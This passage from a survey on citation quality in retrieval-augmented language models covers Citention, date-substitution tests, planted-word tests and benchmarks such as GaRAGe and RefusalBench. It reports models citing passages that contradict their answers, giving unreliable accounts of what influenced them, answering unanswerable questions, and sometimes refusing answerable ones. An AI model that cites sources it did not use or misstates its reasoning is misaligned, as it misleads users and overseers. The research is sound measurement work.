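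On 50 questions about real news articles, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly but gave both a correct answer and complete evidence for only 28%. The corresponding figures were 82% and 8% for Sonnet 4.5, and 78% and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash. This test is much stricter than CiteControl. The models had to cite every annotated sentence in about 240,000 characters of text, and citing a different sentence that stated the same fact did not count.

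CiteControl also always gives the model the documents it needs, which a real search often fails to do. When Banerjee and colleagues searched the full collection of 609 news articles, the top ten results contained at least one needed fact for 82% of 2,255 questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

### Citention: combining three sources of evidence

Buchmann and Gurevych noticed that retrievers were relatively good at finding documents early in the chain, where language models did worst. A retriever can use the question's words, which often resemble those documents more than the answer does. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore built Citention, which supplements a model's own citations without retraining the model.

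1. The model writes an answer with citations. Each cited document gets a score based on how probable the model found that citation marker, and every other document gets 0.
2. Citention reads the model's attention values, the internal weights that determine how much each word of the answer draws on each earlier word. Models compute these in many parallel units called attention heads. For each head, Citention adds up the attention that goes from the answer to a document, divides by the length of the answer, and then averages over the heads.
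3. Two retrievers, BM25 and a dense retriever called Dragon, score each document against the question and answer together.
4. Citention computes a weighted sum of all these scores and cites the *k* documents with the highest totals.

It averages the heads in step 2 in three ways. ICR weights all heads equally and needs no training. QR uses only the 16 or 32 heads that best picked out the relevant documents in 150 training examples. AT2 removes documents at random, records how much less probable the original answer becomes, and learns head weights that predict this effect.

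For the CiteControl tests, Buchmann and Gurevych trained separate weights for each model and dataset on that dataset's own training questions (development questions for NeoQA), so those results are in-distribution. They also tested Citention on two other datasets. For QASPER, which has questions about scientific articles, they reused the attention weights learned on MuSiQue. For GovReport, which asks for summaries of US government reports, they reused the weights from RepliQA. On both, they refitted the weights for the final sum, so the combined method was partly adapted to the new measure. They kept QR's choice of heads unchanged.

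QASPER and GovReport lack complete evidence labels, so their scores again depend on checkers. The figures for these two datasets are the share of statements that MiniCheck (for QASPER) or TRUE (for GovReport) classified as supported by the top two cited paragraphs. The figures for MuSiQue and NeoQA are filtered recall.

| Model | Test set | Model's own citations | ICR | QR | Dragon | All combined |
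|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MuSiQue | 54.3 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NeoQA | 61.6 | 60.6 | 78.2 | 68.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QASPER | 46.3 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GovReport | 59.0 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | 76.1 | 48.0 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | NeoQA | 81.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | QASPER | 63.5 | 39.9 | 62.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
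| Qwen3-32B | GovReport | 48.3 | 31.2 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |

Combining everything works best on MuSiQue and NeoQA, where it scores between 8 and 27 points higher than these models' own citations. Some of that gain comes from Citention always citing *k* documents, where *k* depends on the number needed, which a deployed system wouldn't know. The model doesn't have this number when it generates its own citations, and its main weakness is citing too few documents. A fairer comparison would fix the number of citations in advance or also penalise extra ones.

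The same caution applies to QASPER and GovReport, where Citention always supplies two paragraphs and the model may cite only one. Attention still found better evidence there than Dragon did, with the same number of paragraphs. Adding the other scores to QR's did not help on either dataset. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute this partly to QASPER's mix of question types, which suit different methods, while the weights in the sum are fixed.

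ICR needs no training, so comparing it with QR shows how much QR gained from choosing attention heads on other datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, this added only about 1 point on GovReport and less on QASPER, so nearly all of the improvement over the model's own citations came from using attention at all. For Qwen3-32B, it added 23 points on QASPER and 30 on GovReport. The heads that find evidence in Wikipedia paragraphs evidently do so in scientific articles too, at least in that model. Measuring a transfer gap would also require testing heads chosen on QASPER and GovReport themselves.

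Citention can't be used with models like GPT-5.2, whose developers don't give outsiders access to the attention values.

### A distribution shift or a harder task?

Llama-3.1-8B scores 99.6 on RepliQA but 54.3 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue may simply be harder, and the drop isn't a transfer gap. Unfamiliar content is an unlikely cause, since models probably saw MuSiQue's Wikipedia paragraphs in training and had little trouble with the newer and fictional texts in RepliQA and BoolQ-M.

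The datasets differ in more than their reasoning. For example, MuSiQue's irrelevant paragraphs were chosen to be confusing, whereas BoolQ-M's are random. Comparisons within MuSiQue and within NeoQA are therefore better evidence than comparisons between datasets that chains of reasoning cause the problem.

Harder questions can still be part of a distribution shift if they become more common. Suppose 10% of the questions a company tests its system on need several documents, but 50% of its users' questions do. With Llama-3.1-8B's scores on RepliQA and MuSiQue, average recall would fall from 95.1 (0.9 × 99.6 + 0.1 × 54.3) to 77.0, even though the model is no worse at either kind of question.

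*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in performance into three parts. The first comes from hard examples that were in the training data but are more common in use, as in the company's case if its test mix matches the data used for tuning. The second comes from a change in the right output for a given input, such as a new rule that even well-known facts need a citation. The third comes from examples that were rare or absent in training. Giving more weight to existing hard examples may be enough for the first part, while the others may require new labels or new data. Estimating the parts requires samples of both the training data and the target data, which outsiders don't have for most language models.

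Training only on easy questions may not prepare a model for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak et al., 2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of language models did on them. Training on only easy or only hard examples did not bring consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty. The paper did not study citations, but a similar test could use CiteControl's data to choose one set of Citention's attention heads on RepliQA and another on MuSiQue, then compare the two sets on MuSiQue. The difference would show a transfer gap between single-document and multi-document citation, although it would also reflect other differences between the datasets.

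## Citing documents that contradict what the model remembers

CiteControl uses fictional people and events so that models can't rely on memory. In ordinary use, a model often remembers something about the subject, and the documents may conflict with what it remembers because a fact has changed since training or because a document is wrong. A model that answers from memory may then cite a passage that contradicts its claim. Abbas and colleagues created such conflicts to measure how often this happens.

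### Changing a date and asking again

Their method, counterfactual substitution, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. It replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again from the edited passages.

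Suppose the passages give 1954 as the year a concert hall opened, and the model answers "The hall opened in 1954 [2]". The program changes every 1954 to 1981. If the model now answers 1981, it took the date from the passages. If it still answers 1954, it took the date from memory and cited a passage that gives 1981. Abbas and colleagues discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the answer gave neither value.

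They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 ASQA questions each.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate (95% interval) | Share of memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% (0.6 to 2.6) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% (4.5 to 9.3) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% (6.1 to 11.2) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% (6.0 to 11.2) | 100% |
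| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% (10.4 to 16.9) | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% (12.6 to 19.4) | 94% |

In the four models above 1.5B, claims from memory carried a citation about as often as claims from the passages did.

Among the Qwen models, the rate tends to rise with size, probably because larger models remember more. When Qwen2.5-7B could give the value without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. But size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

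The rates depend on details of the test. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles. In one passage, they changed every 2016 to 2029 but left the title as "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model that answered 2016 might have taken the year from the title. They noticed the problem when human annotators disagreed with the automatic labels. Editing the titles and excluding values that appear in the question cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate also varied with the number of worked examples in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% with none and 12.6% with four.

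There are also few claims from memory to analyse, particularly outside ASQA. Qwen2.5-7B produced only four on ELI5 and three on QAMPARI, where few answers contain a number that the program can edit. These are too few to show whether the rate changes with the type of question.

### How the size of the edit changes the rate

Most tests of distribution shift compare two datasets that differ in many ways. Here, Abbas and colleagues could vary the strength of the shift while keeping the questions and the model the same.

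| Distance of the false date from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The further the documents departed from the truth, the more often both models answered from memory. A far edit can move a recent film's release into the nineteenth century, and a good model should reject such a date. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the rate of answering from memory as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence, and consider the rate on near edits the best estimate of reliance on memory.

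Resistance to an edit also doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory. A model may take 1954 from a passage and still reject 1981 when the passage is edited. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a conflict between the passage and the model's memory shows which one the model follows in that case, but not which one it used when they agreed.

### Should a model repeat a planted falsehood?

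When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited those passages. This is correct by the test's standard, because the citation shows where the date came from. But the answer would mislead a reader who wanted to know when the iPhone came out.

Qwen2.5-14B often gave a more useful answer. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year with citations but added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, it gave both values and flagged the source as doubtful. The 7B model did so once. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because the answers state the planted value. Excluding them would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

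The majority label from three human annotators matched the automatic label on 83% of 116 answers from the 14B model. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators attributed the answer to memory, while the program attributed it to the passages. Most of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

The right behaviour depends on what the user wants. Someone asking about a company's internal files usually wants to know what is in them, even if it contradicts the model's memory, while someone checking a public fact would want a warning about the conflict. The model can serve both by reporting the document's value, citing it and noting the disagreement. If the model answers from memory instead, it should disclose this or leave out the citation, as Wallat and colleagues recommend.

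Instructions can greatly affect whether a model follows a document or its own memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a question and a sentence containing a false answer. When told to rely only on the document, the models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

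The same study also tested larger commercial models. Given a single contradicting sentence and no instruction about which source to prefer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. So the rise with size among the Qwen models may not continue in commercial models. However, when the models answered before seeing the contradicting sentence, Claude followed it only 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata measured answers, not citations, so how often these models cite a document that contradicts them remains unknown.

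### Why entailment models missed the contradiction

In one case, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two of those passages. A citation checker should catch this easily, since the claim and the passages give different years.

The entailment model that Abbas and colleagues used could not reliably tell whether a claim came from Qwen2.5-7B's memory or from the retrieved passages. It compared each of 408 cited claims with the passage cited for it, and its AUROC for separating the two sources was 0.532, with an interval from 0.415 to 0.646 that includes chance. Claims from memory got higher support scores on average (0.329) than claims from the passages (0.214). Three other entailment models, which compared claims with all the retrieved passages, did little better.

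Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which the model picks a passage because it agrees with the answer, so the passage passes a check for agreement. That explanation holds for ordinary documents but not for this result, because the edits had removed the agreement. None of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the claimed value, while 96.5% of those cited for claims drawn from the passages did, so a perfect checker would have scored close to 1.

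These entailment models therefore overlooked a changed number. Entailment models did far better on short edited claims in tests by Ding and colleagues, so the longer passages here may have made the contradiction harder to detect. The sentences may also have included other details missing from the cited passage, which would lower both groups' scores. A strong language model might well notice the conflicting dates, but Abbas and colleagues did not try one as a checker.

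### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

A more successful method uses the model's own predictions. The program runs the model over the answer twice, once with the passages and once without, and looks at the position where the disputed number appears. There it measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible:

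*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token. The signal is the change in entropy:

change = *H* without passages − *H* with passages

If the model is sure of "1954" without the passages, adding them changes little, which suggests the date came from memory. If it becomes sure only with the passages, the date probably came from them. Comparing the model's confidence in the date with and without the passages gave an average AUROC of 0.79 over the six models and about 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B. A similar comparison over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, since most words in a sentence provide no evidence of where the date came from. Removing one passage at a time gave only about 0.61. When several passages contain the same fact, the model can still find it in another one.

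An AUROC of 0.79 is not good enough to act on when so few claims come from memory. Suppose a system flags 100 claims as coming from memory, and 45 of them really do. That is the best precision Abbas and colleagues observed. The flags correct 45 misleading citations but cast doubt on 55 sound ones, for a net loss of 10. If *c* is the cost of missing a claim from memory relative to the cost of a false flag, flagging pays only when

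precision > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a missed claim and an unnecessary flag are equally bad, the threshold for flagging is 50%. If a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging would have reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures also assume that the system knows which number to examine. When the program had to search all the numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

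### Knowing a fact and using it

Comparing predictions detects what a model can recall, but the model doesn't always use that information in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the value without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. On the claims it could recall, the method's AUROC was only 0.651.

This also affects how researchers define provenance. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove a piece of information instead of changing it, then sample four new answers. If the model's original answer was the one the information points to, they classify the information as influential when at most one new answer repeats it, and as not influential when at least three do. A removal test like this would probably classify most of those 191 claims, about 45% of Qwen2.5-7B's total, as independent of the passages, while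 substitution classifies them as taken from the passages. Readers therefore need to know which test produced a provenance rate in order to interpret it.

Zhou and colleagues used their removal test to see whether models can report what influenced them. Each model ended its answer with a line naming what it had relied on. For suggestions from users, the reports of eleven leading models had a balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Fine-tuning four open models on labels from the test raised their accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90.

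The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. After training on four kinds, including retrieved passages, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on unfamiliar passages that supported a wrong answer. But a version trained only on user suggestions fell from 0.72 to 0.53 at reporting the influence of software tools, because it had learned to credit either the user or nobody.

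Researchers can also use a model's internal activations to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the text, an approach Abbas and colleagues did not test. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of three open models. For some examples, they removed a name that the model knew, so it had to use memory. For others, they left in a name that the model didn't know, so it had to read the text. The classifiers reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, and between 92% and 99% accuracy on two question sets they hadn't trained on. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording explained only part of this performance. Each example made only one source available, whereas post-rationalised citations arise when the model can use both memory and the text.

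The activations also affect what a model reports about its sources. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a question, replaced the document in its stored activations, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In their main test, replacing the document never changed the report. When they copied the activations for the question and answer from a run with a different document, the report always matched that other run. The model was therefore relying on information stored while it was answering, not rereading the document. It is still unclear whether that information records what the model used or only what was available.

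### Citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues had earlier tested post-rationalisation by adding words to passages instead of replacing them. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to give cited answers, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. If the model now cited that other passage for the phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalised.

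This happened in 12% of cases when they added the phrase to a random passage, 55% when they added it to a passage the model had cited for something else, and 57% when they added it to a relevant passage the model hadn't cited. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of answers that repeated the original phrase. The setup may also have encouraged the behaviour, because under its standard prompt the model first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

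Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and planted four words from the model's answer in a relevant but uncited passage. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web pages. The prompt and scoring were the same throughout, so a rate measured on one dataset is a poor guide to how a model will behave on another.

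They also checked how often the model cited each passage without the planted words. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, this rate was 100%, because they had chosen those passages for being cited. With the planted words, the model still cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time, but it cited them for the planted claim only 11% to 20% of the time.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The training made none of them less likely to follow the planted words, and one became slightly more likely to do so on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%). The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

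Planting words in a passage tests how a model chooses a citation, but it doesn't show where the model's answer came from. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After they planted "Heath Ledger plays the" in a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. It may still have taken the answer from the Ledger article, which remained among the passages. Khan and Bhuyan note that the planted words are in the passage, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

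### How one model decides to cite

Models may choose citations by matching words or names because they decide what to cite separately from finding the answer. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control this decision. They asked the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and gave it one document that either contained the answer or was about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

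Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching, which copies the activations of one component from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Their measure was the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

For example, if the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the score is 3/6, which means that copying that one component restored half of the difference.

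The process they found starts with names. In the first layer, the model processes "Uganda" in the document in a way that marks the "Uganda" in the question as a match. Components in the middle layers pass this signal on, and later components raise the probability of a citation. Disrupting one middle-layer component removed over 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single component could restore all of it. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences.

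Models may keep citing edited passages because they match names, and changing a date leaves the name in place. But the experiment may exaggerate the role of names, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to identify the relevant one. A better test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90% of missing citations on the simple questions by making the components they had identified 20% stronger. The same change, without further tuning, also helped on a set of 6,808 questions that require several documents, but the share with exactly the right citations rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. Van Dort and Heuss studied one model and did not trace how it produces the answer, so they could not establish how far the processes of answering and citing overlap.

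## Citing from irrelevant, private and dated documents: GaRAGe

Abbas and colleagues planted false dates in passages, and FineRef's distractor test swapped in an off-topic text. Ordinary search results can also be off-topic or out of date without being altered. For *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people label each passage in such results. The benchmark tests whether a model cites the useful passages, and whether it declines to answer when there are none.

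### How people labelled the passages

A language model searched the web on a given topic and combined what it found into questions that need several sources. For each question, a program then ran a set of narrower searches, and a reranker kept the closest results. For some questions, Sorodoc and colleagues skipped the reranker and picked results at random to add noise. The benchmark has 2,366 questions with about 15 passages each.

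About 87% of the passages come from the web. The rest come from four collections that stand in for private files: Enron employees' emails, company filings, abstracts of scientific papers and troubleshooting guides for Amazon's cloud services. Questions on these subjects can have both private and web passages. Other researchers had already published work on all four collections, so models may have seen parts of them in training, which is less likely for a company's own files.

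Professional annotators sorted the questions by how quickly their answers go out of date. Fast-changing questions (17.5%), such as which two quarterbacks threw for more than 100 yards in the NFL playoffs, need information from the past seven days. Older information is acceptable for slow-changing questions (49.6%), and the answers to static questions (33.0%) don't change.

The annotators then labelled each passage:

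| Label | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Answers the question | 31.2% |
| Gives related information | 26.4% |
| Outdated | 7.8% |
| Of unknown age | 8.0% |
| Irrelevant | 26.6% |

Finally, they wrote a reference answer with citations, using only relevant passages. For 427 questions (18%), the passages were not good enough, and the reference answer says so.

### What GaRAGe measures

- **Relevance-aware factuality (RAF)** is the share of answers that address the question adequately and contain no sentence that lacks support from the relevant passages. GPT-4o judges both conditions.
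- **Attribution F1** compares the passages that the model cites with those that the reference answer cites. Precision is the share of the model's citations that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's citations that the model includes.
- **Deflection** is the share of the 427 unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer.

Suppose a user asks why the ferry to an island stopped last week. Passage 2 reports an engine failure, and passage 4 adds that the ferry will return on Monday. Passage 5 is an old travel guide that gives the crossing time as 40 minutes, and the annotators marked it irrelevant. The reference answer cites passages 2 and 4. The model's answer makes two true statements, that the engine failed (citing passage 2) and that the crossing takes 40 minutes (citing passage 5).

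| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ALCE citation recall and precision | 1 and 1, because each passage supports its sentence |
| Factuality against all passages | pass |
| Factuality against relevant passages | fail, because only passage 5 gives the crossing time |
| Attribution precision, recall and F1 | 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 |

Neither of GaRAGe's measures shows that each citation supports its own sentence. RAF doesn't take citation numbers into account, so the answer would pass if passage 2 also gave the crossing time, even with passage 5 cited for it. Attribution F1 doesn't take the content of the sentences into account, so a model that cited passage 4 for the engine failure and passage 2 for the Monday return would score a perfect 1 even though both citations were wrong.

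### How the models scored

Sorodoc and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They prompted the models to use only the search results, cite them, and say so if the results were insufficient. The table shows percentage scores for six of the models.

| Model | Fully supported by any passages | Fully supported by relevant passages | RAF | Attribution F1 | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
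| Nova Pro | 74.5 | 68.3 | 60.7 | 53.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.1 | 67.8 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 56.2 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.1 | 57.7 | 52.9 | 50.8 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5 | 51.8 | 48.9 | 58.6 | 25.3 |
| Nova Micro | 48.8 | 39.9 | 37.2 | 58.9 | 7.0 |

The medians over all 11 models were 48.9 for RAF, 53.0 for attribution F1 and 17.1 for deflection. The gap between the first two columns, 6 to 17 points here, comes from answers that rely on passages the annotators had ruled out.

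RAF is a strict score because one bad sentence makes the whole answer fail. If an answer has ten sentences and each has a 95% chance of passing, the answer passes only about 60% of the time. The best models may therefore have had a low error rate per sentence.

The best attribution F1 in the test, 58.9%, is only about nine points above what a system would score by citing every passage. Reference answers cite about five passages on average, so citing all 15 would give a precision of about 33%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 50%. Nova Micro achieved the best score by citing many passages (75.8% recall, 48.2% precision), although its RAF was among the lowest. However, the measure is too strict about alternative sources. Nearly nine of the 15 passages typically answer the question or give related information, so a model can be marked down for citing a good passage that the annotator did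 not use.

### Private and fast-changing questions

RAF was more than 10 points lower on questions about the private collections than on general web questions. The obvious explanation is that a smaller share of the retrieved passages was relevant, averaging 47.8% for Enron questions and 85.6% for general ones. Across the whole benchmark, RAF fell by about 10 points when the share of relevant passages dropped from high (over 66%) to medium, and by another 20 when it dropped to low (under 33%). Sorodoc and colleagues don't compare private and web questions with equally relevant passages, so their results can't show whether private documents are inherently harder to use.

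Four of the five larger models scored 7 to 10 points lower on fast-changing questions than on the benchmark as a whole. Nova Pro, for example, dropped from 60.7 to 51.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped only 2 points, to 46.7. An outdated passage is hard to detect because it can match the question perfectly and fully support the answer, so a checker that compares only the claim and the passage will approve it. To catch the error, the checker also needs the passage's date and some idea of how quickly the fact changes.

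These breakdowns use RAF, so they show that answers relied more on unsuitable material, not how much the citations themselves got worse.

### Declining to answer

If no passage supports an answer, every citation attached to that answer is wrong. The system can avoid a bad citation only by declining to answer, or by answering without citations and admitting that the search found no support. Declining is therefore part of citing well, although most citation scores don't reward it.

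One question in GaRAGe is how recent findings on malaria outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo affect global health strategies. The annotators judged the passages insufficient to answer it. One passage, about two years old, reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had updated its advice on malaria prevention. Qwen2.5-32B presented this update as a response to the Congolese findings and cited four passages. A passage about the update supports the statement that the WHO changed its advice, but not the link to the outbreaks, which the question was about.

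The models answered too readily. GPT-4o had the best deflection score, but it still answered about 294 of the 427 unanswerable questions. Those answers made up roughly 13% of all the answers it gave. It declined only 2.3% of the answerable questions, and no model declined more than 3.3% of them.

A score based only on support can encourage this. ALCE gives an uncited sentence a recall of 0, so a refusal scores no better than a fabricated answer. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes the same rule for human assessment. Trust-Align leaves refusals out of the average, which creates the opposite incentive. GaRAGe avoids both problems by reporting deflection separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

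### Newer models on altered GaRAGe questions

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on altered versions of 100 GaRAGe questions, each with ten passages. Language models edited the question or the passages to introduce a defect, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. Mild defects left the question answerable, while more serious ones meant the model should refuse to answer. Four models had to approve each edit, which left 1,506 test items. A human expert approved 88% of a sample of these items.

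The models had to either answer or return a code for the reason they refused. DeepSeek-R1 did best, refusing for the right reason on 47.4% of the unanswerable items. Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 36.1%, compared with 73.0% on a similar test with a single source passage. These figures can't be compared directly with GaRAGe's deflection scores, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure here, even though it is much better than an answer for a reader worried about false citations.

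Some models, including Nova Premier, answered questions they should have declined. Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the unanswerable items. GPT-4o declined too often, answering only 49 of the answerable items, compared with 357 for Nova Premier. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o had hardly ever declined without cause. The edited questions are trickier, but the list of refusal codes may also have made it more likely to refuse. A model's tendency to decline therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup.

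When the models did answer an answerable item, their RAF was between 83% and 96%. Muhamed and colleagues had deliberately started from questions on which leading models had a perfect RAF, so these high scores don't mean that the problem in GaRAGe had been solved.

### RARE and CRUMQs: answers without citation scores

Two other benchmarks test shifting or insufficient documents on a larger scale, but neither scores the citations in an answer.

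*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) builds 48,322 questions from company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. A language model extracts facts from the documents, links those that share a name or other item, and turns them into questions. The same process can generate more questions as new documents come out.

The test then alters the question, for instance by adding typos, or changes the document by rewording it or deleting the answer. It also uses documents returned by three real retrievers. If a model can answer a question without documents, it must give that answer every time. If it can't, it must answer when the document contains the answer and say it doesn't know when the document doesn't. The robustness score is the share of responses that follow these rules.

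Overall scores for nine models ranged from 0.422 (GPT-4.1-mini) to 0.566 (Qwen3-14B), with GPT-4.1 at 0.542. Scores were lower with altered documents than with altered questions. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.645 when only the question changed and 0.438 when only the document did. Zeng and colleagues call documents the weak point of every model, but the two models with the lowest overall scores did even worse with real search results.

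RARE checks answers by matching their text or meaning to a reference. If someone deletes the answer from the document and the model supplies it from memory, RARE counts the response as robust. If the model also cites the document, the citation is false, and a citation score should penalise it. A system could therefore raise its RARE score by relying more on memory while its citations got worse.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, call their questions CRUMQs. The goal is to ask about things that neither the document collection nor the model's memory contains:

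1. A program extracts topics from an existing collection and gathers recent news and scientific articles on them, most of them probably published after the models' training ended.
2. A language model writes questions that combine two to six extracts, at least one of them from the new articles.
3. The program searches the original collection for each question and discards the question if the top ten results can answer it.
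4. A final check removes questions that don't need several steps of reasoning or whose answers are faulty.

This produced 3,048 questions. Systems built on GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded acceptably, for instance by declining, to only 23% to 28% of them. They also gave the expected answer to between 12% and 19%, so they could answer some of the questions from memory or with a good guess. Although these answers were correct, no citation to the collection could adequately support them, because it held no adequate source.

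In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave models all the source texts and asked which paragraphs supported the answer. This task is related to citing, but it doesn't show what a model would cite in its own answer.

If a model answers when it should have declined because the documents don't contain the answer, no citation can support what it says, so answer robustness is informative about citations in that case. When the documents do contain the answer, an answer score doesn't show whether the citations are right.

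### A 2026 test that scores both

Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026), in *Attribute or Abstain*, score together whether sources support a system's answers and whether it declines to answer when it should. Their 150 queries concern companies in six African countries, where public information is sparse, and 24 of them name companies that don't exist. They tested three systems that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Two were simple. One searched a fixed collection with BM25, and the other read the top five web results. Both had to give a source for each detail, such as a company's city, or leave that detail blank.

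About 98% of the simple systems' claims had support, and neither system stated anything about a fictitious company. But this caution also led them to omit details. The web system supplied 78% of the details that public pages could support, and the BM25 system supplied 63%. The third system, an agent that searched in several steps, averaged 68% support per query. It reported on real companies instead for five of the fictitious names and did no research on the other 19.

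The simple systems did far better at declining than any model in GaRAGe, but their task was easier. It is easier to decide whether a page gives a company's city than whether 15 passages are enough for a long answer, and an explicit option to leave the answer blank makes declining easy. The research assistant in *MuninAI* (2026) applies a similar rule to free text by requiring the model to quote a supporting sentence before it may answer. Some agents seem to recognise the problem without acting on it. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), search agents that pushed back usually identified the right reason, and the main difficulty was getting agents to commit to not answering.

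An AI judge produced the support labels in the African test, and the attempt to validate them failed. Two human annotators, working together, gave the same label as the judge on 76 of 102 claims, but Cohen's kappa was −0.04, no better than chance. In 18 of the 26 disagreements, the system had named the wrong company and cited a page that described that company accurately. The annotators accepted these citations as supported, but the judge followed the written guidelines and counted them as errors because the user had asked about a different company.

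## Citing across languages

A model may overlook a relevant, current passage because it is in Swahili. Any system that searches in several languages faces this problem, since the best source is often in a different language from the question. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested whether models cite a document less reliably when only its language changes.

### Translating one document at a time

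They started from 270 English questions in ELI5, for which people had already collected relevant web documents, about 3.5 per question.

1. Google Translate converts the documents into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.
2. OpenAI's o3 writes a short answer from the English documents, with one citation per sentence.
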